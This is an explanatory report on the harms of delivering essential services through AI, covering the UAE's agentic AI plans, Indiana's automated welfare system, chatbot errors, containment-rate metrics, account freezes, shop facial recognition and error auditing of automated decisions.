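# Harms of delivering essential services through AI, apart from job losses

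## What AI service delivery is and what people can lose by it

AI service delivery means using an artificial intelligence (AI) system to deal with the people a service is for, to make decisions about them, or both. Banks, health insurers, government departments and shops all do it, some for a single step such as the first phone call and some for the whole transaction. It matters most for essential services, which people cannot easily go without, such as a bank account, medical treatment, a residence permit, a pension, or groceries for someone who cannot leave home. People gain access at night, shorter queues and, often, service in their own language. They can also lose by it, and most of the losses become apparent only when the service turns someone down. This report does not cover job losses.

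### Answering, deciding, acting

An AI system can take three roles in a service, and many systems take more than one.

An AI system can answer people's questions. For example, a bank customer whose card fails at a till opens the bank's app, and a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, tells her that the bank has blocked the card and explains how to unblock it. The chatbot makes no decision about her, but a wrong answer can harm her as much as a wrong decision if she acts on it.

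AI can make the decision or prepare it for someone else to sign. Health insurers, for example, often require prior authorization, meaning their approval before treatment starts. An AI system can read the doctor's request, compare it with the insurer's criteria and recommend a yes or a no. This happens in WISeR, a pilot begun in 2026 by Medicare, the US health programme for older people. A refusal here means any decision that denies, cuts, delays or withdraws a service, so a request left unanswered for three weeks counts as refused for those three weeks. Preparing a decision can amount to making it if the person who signs has little time to look or can see little besides the recommendation.

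AI can also act for the customer. A shopper asks an assistant to buy the week's groceries for under sixty pounds, and the assistant compares shops, fills the basket and pays. An AI agent is software that carries out a chain of steps like this without a person approving each one. Governments and vendors prefer the term "agentic AI". The grocery assistant is also an AI intermediary, a system that stands between a person and a provider and works for one of them. Which one it works for matters, because a shop's assistant will normally look only at that shop, while the shopper's own can look at every shop in town.

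A government can combine all three roles in a single system, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is about to do for nearly everything it provides.

### The UAE plan

In April 2026 the UAE government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, spoke of models that can run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the state would assess ministers and heads of agencies over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards and their command of the tools. The announcement covers cost, productivity and speed at length but doesn't mention what happens to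 a person whom an agent turns down. Officials assessed partly on how fast they adopt AI have little to gain from keeping a slower service for unusual cases.

The same Cabinet meeting approved some more technical measures that may matter as much to such a person. One is a single federal model for designing services, which replaces the separate approaches of different departments. Another makes digital records the official source of core data about people. A third lets federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector share data, so that the state collects each fact once and uses it many times. This could save people from entering the same address on many forms, but an error in the state's record of that address would reach every office that relies on it.

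In May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert, in four groups covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and told each minister to lead a team for the work, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It also launched training for 80,000 federal employees and ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care. The law is to cover legal liability and patients' rights, among other things, so the government has at least begun work on safeguards in one sector. At a retreat of more than 400 ministers and senior officials, the Dubai Media Office reported, the government launched its first agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* describes a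 workshop at which federal bodies had to pick services they could redesign around agents and launch within 90 days.

On 23 November, Sheikh Mohammed presented Mira, the UAE government's AI assistant for the public, to about 1,000 federal officials. He described it as one interface for all government services, on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. According to his statement, which appears in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد الشكل الجديد لخدمات حكومة الإمارات* (2026), Mira will answer questions about government transactions and carry them out, coordinating with the departments involved. His examples included a patient following up appointments, a pensioner asking about a pension and a citizen renewing a passport. Under the timetable in Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (2026), Mira will cover residency, identity documents,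 passports, education and health care first, and all government services by the end of 2027. It will also prepare customers' documents.

That last feature puts Mira in an odd position. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, described it as both the personal assistant for the UAE government and an assistant that works for all citizens and residents. Customers have to deal with a private adviser's mistakes on a form, while the state is responsible if an official misreads a correct one. When the state's assistant fills in the form and the state's systems assess it, the customer may have trouble finding out which step went wrong.

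Two days later the Cabinet told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira by set dates. It also approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, on which departments will build and run their agents through a single gateway. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. The accuracy target is unclear, because an office that already gets 95 cases in 100 right cannot raise that figure by 90 per cent. The target would make sense as a 90 per cent cut in errors, but measuring that cut requires an error count from before the agents were introduced.

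*مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026), a report in the Abu Dhabi daily Al-Ittihad, describes Mira in its headline as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. "Exclusive" could mean only that Mira absorbs the government's other apps and websites. It leaves open whether the staffed service centres will stay, which may matter more than anything else in the plan to someone Mira refuses.

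Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 technology companies and institutions had joined FedAI by the end of November, and that the government was holding workshops to get its departments ready for Mira sooner. As of early December 2026, the UAE has some agents at work, targets due in 2028, and a launch date for its public assistant. There will be no evidence of how the assistant affects people until they use it.

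UAE government bodies completed 308 million digital transactions in 2025 across 1,633 digital services, according to the newsletter Middle East AI News. If AI agents handled half of those, 154 million a year, and got one in a thousand wrong, which would be an excellent record, they would still make 154,000 mistakes a year, or about 420 a day. The people affected would have to notice the mistakes and get them put right. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 308 million were ordinary digital transactions and the 50 per cent target counts services and operations, which differ widely in volume.

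Other governments are also adopting AI. Dubai, which runs its own services alongside the federal ones, started a programme in October 2026 to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI agents across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). It also plans to add more than 180 services to its single, AI-powered app by the end of February 2027, according to Gulf News' *More than 180 new services are set to be added to 'DubaiNow'*. France has a narrower, older system. In 2021 its tax authority began using image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools, first in nine regions and then across the mainland. By 2024 press reports put the number found at more than 120,000. The AI prepares the decision by picking out properties, and officials then look into the owners.

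### What a staffed counter supplies besides the decision

When Al Gergawi introduced the assistant Mira, he recalled that Sheikh Mohammed used to visit government service centres looking for obstacles between customers and employees, and at one point ordered the removal of the doors between them. Mira will replace many meetings between customers and employees, which raises the question of what people gained from meeting employees directly.

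They got a yes or a no, which an AI system can also give, and they could ask why. A usable reason gives the rule and the fact that produced the result, precisely enough for the person to dispute either. "The limit is 1,900 a month and our records show 2,550" is usable because the applicant can find out where the 2,550 came from, while "You do not meet our criteria" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

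They could ask an official or employee to use discretion, the power to depart from the usual rule in a particular case, as when a registrar accepts a late form from someone who was in hospital on the closing date. They could get a second look, sometimes through a formal appeal, which asks the provider or a body above it to decide again, but more often because a clerk noticed a number that looked wrong and checked it before sending the letter. Where there were several providers, they could also get a different judgement. Two bank managers may judge the same application differently, and the applicant needs only one of them to agree.

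The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote the standard account of such work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion in their work. He argued that, for the public, their combined decisions and routines are the policy, whatever the statute contains. These workers improvise because legislatures can't foresee every case and offices don't have enough staff for the cases they get.

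Lipsky did not find the improvising especially kind. Workers with too many clients ration their attention. They let people wait until some give up, favour clients who will make the figures look good, and sort the rest by stereotype. The discretion that lets one clerk accept a late form lets another reject a form because of the surname on it. Lipsky's account is therefore little help in defending the old in-person service as it was, but it is useful for understanding what that service did.

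Courts have treated some of this as a matter of right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city ended their welfare payments. Recipients got a letter and could reply in writing, but could not appear in person until after the money had stopped. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Constitution requires a hearing before payments stop. The recipient must have timely notice with the reasons, a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses, a lawyer if she can find one, and an impartial decision-maker who states the reasons for the result and the evidence behind it. The majority reasoned that someone who lives on welfare and loses it by mistake has nothing to live on while she proves the mistake. The Court also held that the form of the hearing must suit the people who use it, and thought written replies unrealistic for many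 recipients, who lacked the schooling to write them well. Services that deal with people through a chat window now raise the same question of whether the form suits its users.

Justice Hugo Black's dissent still has force. He argued that if the state must hold a hearing before removing anyone from the rolls, it will take longer to add people, and the needy will wait. Procedure costs money. The Court later drew back, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing of this kind. *Goldberg* also binds only American public authorities. A bank or a shop owes its customers only what statute and contract provide, which is often less. Still, the list in *Goldberg* is a useful description of what a fair refusal contains, and AI weakens Black's objection somewhat, since software can draft a notice or assemble a file at very little cost.

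*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, uses student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands to show how automation moved discretion from clerks to system designers. At first, officials handled cases themselves and kept paper files. Later they worked at screens, with templates and decision trees that narrowed what they could do. Finally, computers processed cases from start to finish, and the remaining officials designed the system, managed it, or answered complaints. Designers now decided in advance, for every applicant, what counts as income or as living alone. Bovens and Zouridis accepted that the new system applied the law almost perfectly, but they worried about difficult cases and about the power of designers whom voters and applicants never meet.

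The 2002 systems followed written rules. Much of today's AI learns its rules from past data, so there may be no line of code that records a designer's decision, and the reason for a refusal is harder to find. However, a language model can read a rambling letter about a hospital stay, which the decision trees of 2002 could not. Whether it may act on the letter depends on the powers the provider has given it.

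### Why it is worse with nowhere else to go

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a bad provider by leaving or by complaining. A customer who is refused a refund on a kettle for no good reason loses the price of the kettle, but she can take her business elsewhere. If every shop uses the same or very similar algorithms to decide refunds, a condition known as algorithmic monoculture, leaving achieves little and she can only complain. Complaining may not help either if the complaint goes to a system that works from the same data.

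Public services start from a worse position, since a country has only one passport authority. Someone badly served there could only try another clerk or come back on another day. This variation is unfair in some ways, and the UAE's single model for services will remove some injustices along with it. But variation also limits the damage that one mistake can do. A clerk who misreads a rule affects only the people she serves, while a system that misapplies it affects everyone in the same situation at once. The error continues until somebody notices, and the people best placed to notice are those the system has just refused.

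### One applicant, from first contact to appeal

Irena is imaginary, but nothing in her case is unusual. She is 61, lives alone and cleans offices for 1,150 euros a month. She applies for a rent allowance open to households with incomes below 1,900 euros a month.

The allowance office now takes applications through an AI assistant on the phone. To log in, Irena must match her face to a nine-year-old identity photograph, and the match fails. She goes to the library, borrows a newer phone from a neighbour and gets in on the third evening. Administrative burden is the time, effort and distress it takes to get a service one is entitled to. If Irena had given up on the second evening, the office would not have recorded a refusal.

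The assistant fills in the form from official records, and the office refuses her within a minute. The population register still lists her son at her address, with his old wage of 1,400, although he moved abroad in the spring. The decision matches the record, but the record is out of date, and the same error will affect other parents whose children left without updating the register. If the office also screens for fraud, the undeclared second wage may get her wrongly flagged as a cheat, which is known as a false positive.

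Irena gets a message on her phone that reads "household income exceeds the limit". She takes "household" to mean herself and spends an afternoon checking her payslips, which are in order. The message omits the one fact she needs, that the office has counted her son.

A friend guesses what the problem is. Irena has her son's foreign lease, but the rules require a certificate of deregistration, which takes six weeks, and her rent is due in two. A clerk with discretion could accept the lease for now, but Irena would first have to find out whether the office still employs one and how to reach them.

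So she appeals. The reviewer opens the register, sees the son listed there and confirms the refusal. Some appeals succeed, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed refusals that are reversed. It leaves out people who never appealed, and they may account for most of the money the office saves through wrong refusals.

Meanwhile she applies to a housing association, and then to her bank for a small overdraft. Both check the household against the same register, and both refuse. She has now been turned down by every organisation she applied to, which is called systemic rejection. When the certificate finally comes, she tries to upload it, but the national login is out of service that morning, so she can't reach the allowance office, the bank or the register. This is a correlated failure, in which services fail at the same time because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness.

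Before the change, the allowance office had a counter that opened four mornings a week. Irena might have settled the matter there in ten minutes by showing the lease, or she might have queued for two hours and had a clerk lose it. The office could know which outcome was more common only if it had kept count while the counter was open.

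## Whether people can get through and be served

Irena, the imaginary applicant for a rent allowance, took three evenings to log in. Anyone judging a service should first look for people who gave up trying to log in, and then examine its decisions, because figures on errors and appeals cover only those who got in.

### What it costs to ask

The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan popularized the term "administrative burden" in their 2018 book of that name. They divide the burden into learning costs (finding out that a service exists and what it requires), compliance costs (forms, documents and waiting) and psychological costs such as stress and shame.

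Small administrative obstacles can stop people from getting benefits they need. American households on food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), have to renew their claims, usually with an interview. Those given an interview date later in the month have less time to rebook if they miss it. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that households with later dates were over 20 per cent less likely to renew. Those who failed to renew because of the date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most came back quickly, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year. The paper also found that the households that dropped out were as needy as the average recipient.

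That last finding bears on an old argument for making benefits harder to claim. Some economists hold that a queue or a long form deters people who have better uses for their time, so the money goes to those who need it most. Others reply that the neediest people find forms hardest, because of illness, little schooling or a chaotic week. Both could be right about different applicants.

Automation can greatly reduce the work of getting a service. An AI phone agent can answer at three in the morning and speak Polish. But automation can also add to that work, sometimes in the same call. A clerk who gets a handwritten lease or a foreign certificate can work out what it says or ask about it, while software may reject it as invalid and ask for it again. Automated systems can also fail people whose problems don't fit the menu. Suppose a widow finds that her bank has taken two payments from a joint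 account she thought it had closed. She needs to report a death, dispute the payments and close the account, and an older chatbot will pick one of the three. A current language model will understand her, but it can only do what the bank has connected it to. If the bank gave it no way to return the money, she will get a sympathetic explanation of the bank's policy but no refund.

The system may also give a wrong answer that the customer acts on. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and got the reply that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.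 Moffatt got his money because he kept a screenshot and was willing to bring a case over a few hundred dollars.

A person who answers the phone can fix any of these failures if they have the power to act, but without such a person the widow can only call again.

### Indiana, 2007 to 2009

The best evidence on what happens when a state removes the caseworker predates the current generation of AI. In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, for Medicaid, which pays the medical bills of people on low incomes, and for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which makes small cash payments to poor families with children. The governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted less fraud, lower costs and better service. The state kept the final decision on who qualified.

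Before IBM's system, a caseworker looked after a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, software put each task in a queue, and callers spoke to a different operator every time. The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. About 11,000 documents sat unprocessed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. One missing document could get an application denied, and operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate. Some operators who had fallen behind recommended denials to make their work look prompt. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she rang to explain. Her story comes from the state's later lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had an interest in making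 the system look bad.

IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the expansion in January 2009. That left 33 counties with the old caseworkers, and Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used them as the comparison. Their records covered nearly three million recipients, linked to tax data. The method, called difference-in-differences, comes down to one equation:

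log(y_ct) = μ_c + δ_t + βD_ct + γX_ct + ε_ct

Here y is the number of people enrolled in county c in month t. The term μ accounts for permanent differences between counties, δ for anything that affected all counties in the same month, and X for the make-up of the county's population. D is 0 until IBM's system arrives in a county and 1 afterwards, and ε is random error. β is the remaining difference between the change in the IBM counties and the change in the other counties.

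This comparison is valid only if the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Food stamp enrolment in both had risen and fallen almost together for 18 years, and Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike the others. They also looked at programmes that IBM did not handle. Social Security pensions and Medicare showed almost no change, but Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 per cent, possibly because caseworkers used to tell their clients about it.

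A year after the system arrived, enrolment in the IBM counties was 15 per cent lower than in the others for food stamps, 24 per cent lower for cash aid and 4 per cent lower for Medicaid. Enrolment itself changed by less than these gaps. The 2008 recession was pushing people onto food stamps everywhere, so part of the gap consists of people who would otherwise have joined. The Medicaid gap is the least certain, because it could have been due to chance when Wu and Meyer allowed for the possibility that counties converted at the same time shared other shocks.

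The system reduced the rate of new enrolment by a similar amount in all three programmes, but its effect on people already enrolled differed. In a typical month, the share of recipients who dropped out rose by about one percentage point for cash aid and three quarters of a point for food stamps, and hardly at all for Medicaid. Indiana families on cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change of income in between, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. To check whether families on cash aid were simply worse at coping, Wu and Meyer followed people who received all three benefits at once. These people lost cash aid much more often than food stamps, and almost never lost Medicaid. So how often a service makes people prove they are eligible seems to matter more than who they are.

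The study also shows who gives up. The food stamp figures below compare each group in the IBM counties with the same group in the other counties.

| Group | Earlier income | Disability rate | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 8.9% lower | 6.7% higher | 8.1% higher |
| People who left | 7.9% lower | 5.1% higher | 3.6% higher |
| Everyone enrolled | 2.8% lower | 2.5% higher | 1.5% higher |

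People who joined under the new system were poorer than usual, which means that better-off applicants had given up. Defenders of administrative burden would predict this, and some of those who stayed away were probably not entitled, since overpayments in Indiana fell after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But the people who left were also poorer than usual, more often disabled, and had been on food stamps longer, so the system was pushing out those who needed it most. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the money was now better targeted.

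Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and went back to local offices with more face-to-face contact. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the former IBM counties was still 2 per cent lower than elsewhere. Food stamp enrolment was 3 per cent lower, though that could be chance. The gap in cash aid had closed, probably because time limits meant that most of the recipients had been replaced by new ones. The effect was worse in poorer counties, where food stamp enrolment fell by a further 8 percentage points.

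Today's AI systems would fix some of these problems, since they answer every call immediately and can read a scanned payslip in seconds. They would not by themselves fix a rule that treats one missing document as a refusal to cooperate, or give the woman in hospital someone who could move her interview. The study also can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of IBM doing it badly. A government planning something similar might reasonably expect to do better than Indiana, but Indiana also expected its system to work well.

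### Chatbots and voice agents since 2024

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, became the standard success story in February 2024, when it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant still does most of the customer service work.

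In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot had taken about 2,000 calls a week off its phone lines and that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and kept the jobs, having misjudged how many of its callers still needed a person.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025. In August, KFF Health News reported in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that former officials remembered the previous administration testing and shelving the agent, and that callers were getting answers unrelated to their questions. Two months earlier, the Washington Post had reported that the agency had stopped publishing its call waiting times, so outsiders lost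 the best measure of the service at about the time it changed.

Evidence about shops is thinner and comes mostly from surveys. In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells customer survey software, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries about AI. Nearly one in five of those who had used it for customer service reported no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Qualtrics has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their service, and the models behind these services have improved a great deal since the survey, so the figure may be lower now.

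People also ask general chatbots not run by public bodies about public services and voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists navigating government services among Americans' uses of its chatbot Claude, and reports that about half a percent of US conversations involve questions about elections or voting. Accuracy matters especially for voting, because a voter given the wrong deadline can lose the vote and can't recover it on appeal.

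Companies have tried two ways to prevent such mistakes. One is to give the chatbot official data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes supplying ChatGPT with registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials. The other is to give fewer written answers. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer voters, reports that in early February 2026 Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links is less likely to be wrong, but voters then have to find the answer themselves, as they did before.

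### Why a good containment rate can hide a bad service

Managers of phone lines and chat services often report a containment rate, the share of contacts that end without involving a member of staff. This rate is simple to measure, but it is easily mistaken for the share of people helped.

Suppose 100,000 people ring a benefits line and 70,000 never reach a person, a containment rate of 70 per cent. The agency may well say in a press release that AI resolved 70 per cent of enquiries. If 20 per cent of those 70,000 callers got no help, the AI helped 56,000 people and the agency is counting 14,000 failures as successes.

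If each of those 14,000 people rings twice more and again gets no help and reaches no staff, the line logs 128,000 calls, of which 98,000 end without staff. The containment rate rises to 77 per cent. The service looks better by this measure, even though nobody else got any help and 14,000 people wasted two more calls each.

The agency could detect this with a modest survey. If it phoned a random 1,000 of the 70,000 a week later and 200 still had their problem, the true failure rate would very probably lie between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, or roughly 12,300 to 15,700 people. This assumes that everyone answers. People who have given up on the agency are probably less likely to pick up, so the real figure could be higher. Counting people who ring again within a week about the same problem is cheaper, but it misses anyone who has stopped trying. The equivalent for online services is counting applications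 that people start but never submit, which most systems can already record.

None of this counts against automation if the old phone line did worse. An agency whose human staff answered only half its calls would do better with the system in the example, and could show this by running the same survey on both systems.

### Locked out

People can suddenly lose a service they already have because an automated system flags them. Banks freeze accounts to stop fraud and money laundering, usually after software detects something suspicious. In December 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts over several years because a faulty automated filter suspected a fraudulent deposit. The bank could have held only the suspect deposit, but customers lost access to all their money there for at least two weeks on average.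 A few months earlier the bureau had penalised Bank of America over its handling of unemployment benefits paid onto prepaid cards during the pandemic. A fraud program had automatically frozen accounts, and the bank gave people little recourse when there had been no fraud. This left unemployed people without money for rent or food while they tried to reach the bank by phone.

Shops can also exclude people, including customers who use them as their pharmacy. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones, and the system alerted staff when a customer's face seemed to match. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection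 law, said in a complaint summarised on its website that this meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it sent more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle over 900 alerts for the same person's image. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and CBS News reported that her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy or tracked its mistakes. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Customers had little chance of finding out what had happened, because the company did not tell them about the cameras and discouraged employees from doing so.

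Rite Aid settled in December 2023, so no court tested the allegations. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. If it uses such a system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them on an alert, and must answer their complaints in writing. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*.

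British shops that use facial recognition are now having the same trouble. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post, describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in south London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave. The system, supplied by Facewatch, had raised an alert about somebody else, and both companies blamed the staff for approaching the wrong man. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to prove that he was not on any list. In Cardiff, a B&M store told Byron Long that it had barred him for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. The shop's own cameras showed that he had bought one £7 packet of cat treats. In late November 2026, Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reported that staff at a branch in Bromley had confused Monia Indge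 with someone the system had flagged, escorted her out and banned her nationwide.

If the companies are right, the software worked correctly in these cases and the staff member meant to check the match made the mistake. That is a poor defence of the arrangement, because shops present staff as the safeguard against bad matches. If staff can turn a correct alert into a false accusation, their checks need testing as much as the cameras do. These are individual cases that reached the press, so they don't show how often this happens.

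### Who still gets a person

Siemiatkowski predicted in June 2025 that human customer service would always be a "VIP thing". The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque had already named this idea in *Analog Privilege* (2024), which defines the term as "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and get personal treatment from people instead.

Lévesque argues that when a system watches, sorts or penalises people, the powerful can opt out and the weak can't. In child welfare, for example, software that looks for possible mistreatment flags poor families who get mental health care through Medicaid, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in the data. Most writing on the digital divide assumes that poor people suffer because they are left out, and Lévesque agrees where the system is useful, such as the fast lane at a border, which travellers choose to join and pay for.

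Under Lévesque's theory, a wealthy bank client whose card stops working can call an adviser who knows her name, while someone with 300 dollars in the account has to use the chatbot. Lévesque supports the argument with case studies of legal services and social media rather than with measurements. She leaves open who belongs to the privileged group, and doesn't think it always follows class or race. Abolishing the privilege of human service would be difficult because staff are expensive. If a bank had to give everyone the wealthy client's service, it would probably give everyone something worse, and perhaps stop serving small accounts.

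Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, sets minimum standards for large companies and suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telecoms. It forbids them to rely on automated answering alone and lets callers insist on speaking to a person. They must answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average, and they have until the end of December 2026 to comply. Because the law governs companies, it does little for someone waiting on a welfare office's phone line.

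The European Union has no general right of this kind, but some of its laws grant narrower ones. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other internet intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. Since June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has covered financial services sold at a distance. Where a bank or insurer uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can demand contact with a person before they sign the contract, and afterwards "in justified cases". A frozen account would seem to be as justified a case as any, but the directive leaves that to national authorities and courts.

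A right to reach a person is also of little use if that person cannot solve the problem. Indiana callers who got through spoke to workers who had a queue of tasks, little training and no assigned cases of their own. A useful law would have to cover what the person on the line can see and change. Spain's three-minute rule does not, so a company could meet it by hiring operators who read out the chatbot's answer.

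## How many decisions are wrong, and for whom

A provider can time its phone calls precisely without knowing how many of its decisions are wrong. Complaints and appeals reveal some errors, but they would have missed Irena's refusal if she had believed the message on her phone. To estimate the total number of errors, someone has to take a random sample of decisions and make them again.

### Making the decisions again

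Suppose an allowance office decides 100,000 claims a year, approving 80,000 and refusing 20,000. An auditor draws 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals at random and gives them to experienced caseworkers who can't see the original result. The caseworkers must be free to call the applicant, ask an employer for payslips and look at a foreign lease. If they only reread the file, they will repeat any mistakes in it, as the reviewer did with Irena's appeal. A second caseworker should redo some of the cases, because caseworkers also disagree with each other.

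Suppose the caseworkers find that 150 of the refusals and 40 of the approvals were wrong. Scaled up to the whole year, that makes 3,000 wrongful refusals and 3,200 wrongful approvals, so the office could truthfully report 94 per cent accuracy. But 15 per cent of the people it refused were entitled to the money, give or take about two points because of the sample size. That figure is the useful one for someone deciding whether to appeal a refusal. An entitled person about to apply would need to know how often the office refuses entitled applicants, which is 3,000 out of roughly 79,800, or 3.8 per cent.

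Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals should be counted separately because they harm different people. The state loses money on a wrongful approval and can sometimes recover it, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, who may lose her tenancy. A manager can also reduce one kind of error by making the system stricter or more lenient, but this increases the other kind and may leave overall accuracy unchanged.

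Errors by group are harder to measure. If only 50 of the 1,000 sampled refusals went to people who applied in a foreign language, and 12 of those were wrong, the sample error rate for that group is 24 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 13 to 38 per cent, so the auditor can't tell whether the group does worse than everyone else. Sampling 500 refusals from the group would narrow the range to about four points either way. To do that, the office has to plan for the larger sample in advance and record the language of each application.

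The US food stamp programme has done this kind of audit for decades. Every month, state reviewers draw one random sample of households that receive benefits and another of people whom the state refused or cut off. The federal government uses the first sample to measure payment errors and fines states where they are persistently high, but it doesn't fine states for wrongful refusals. From October 2027, states with high payment error rates will also have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which will give them another reason to refuse applicants when they are unsure.

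### When most of the people flagged are honest

The share of a fraud detector's flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims checked. If 2 per cent of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims will flag 18,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 of the 980,000 honest ones. Of the 67,000 claims flagged, 73 per cent are honest.

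The result surprises people because a detector that catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones is a good detector. But there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the honest claims it flags outnumber the fraudulent claims it catches. The table keeps the detector fixed and changes only the share of claims that are fraudulent.

| Fraudulent share of claims | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
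|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 92% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |

A fraud detector that worked well in a pilot on suspicious cases can do badly on the whole population, where fraud is rarer. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, most of the people it flags will be guilty only if it flags fewer than about 1.8 per cent of honest claims.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to pick housing benefit claims for councils to review. A pilot had suggested that 64 per cent of the claims picked as high risk would turn out to be wrong. In June 2024 the Guardian published figures, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that put the actual share at between 34 and 37 per cent over three years. So more than 200,000 people, nearly two thirds of those picked, were getting the right amount.

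Whether that is tolerable depends on what the office does after a flag. If it makes a short phone call, 49,000 honest people lose ten minutes each. If it stops payments before investigating, it cuts off the income of 49,000 honest households to catch 18,000 frauds.

An average error rate also doesn't show who is wrongly flagged. Terry Carney's *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) cites a study of a tool in Flanders that predicts which jobseekers will be out of work for a long time. The study found that the tool was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly classify foreign-born jobseekers as high-risk as it was native-born ones. If the same ratio applied to the fraud detector above, and a fifth of honest claimants were born abroad, the detector would still flag 5 per cent of honest claims overall, but the rate would be 3.8 per cent for native-born claimants and 9.8 per cent for foreign-born claimants.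 The foreign-born fifth would receive 39 per cent of the false accusations.

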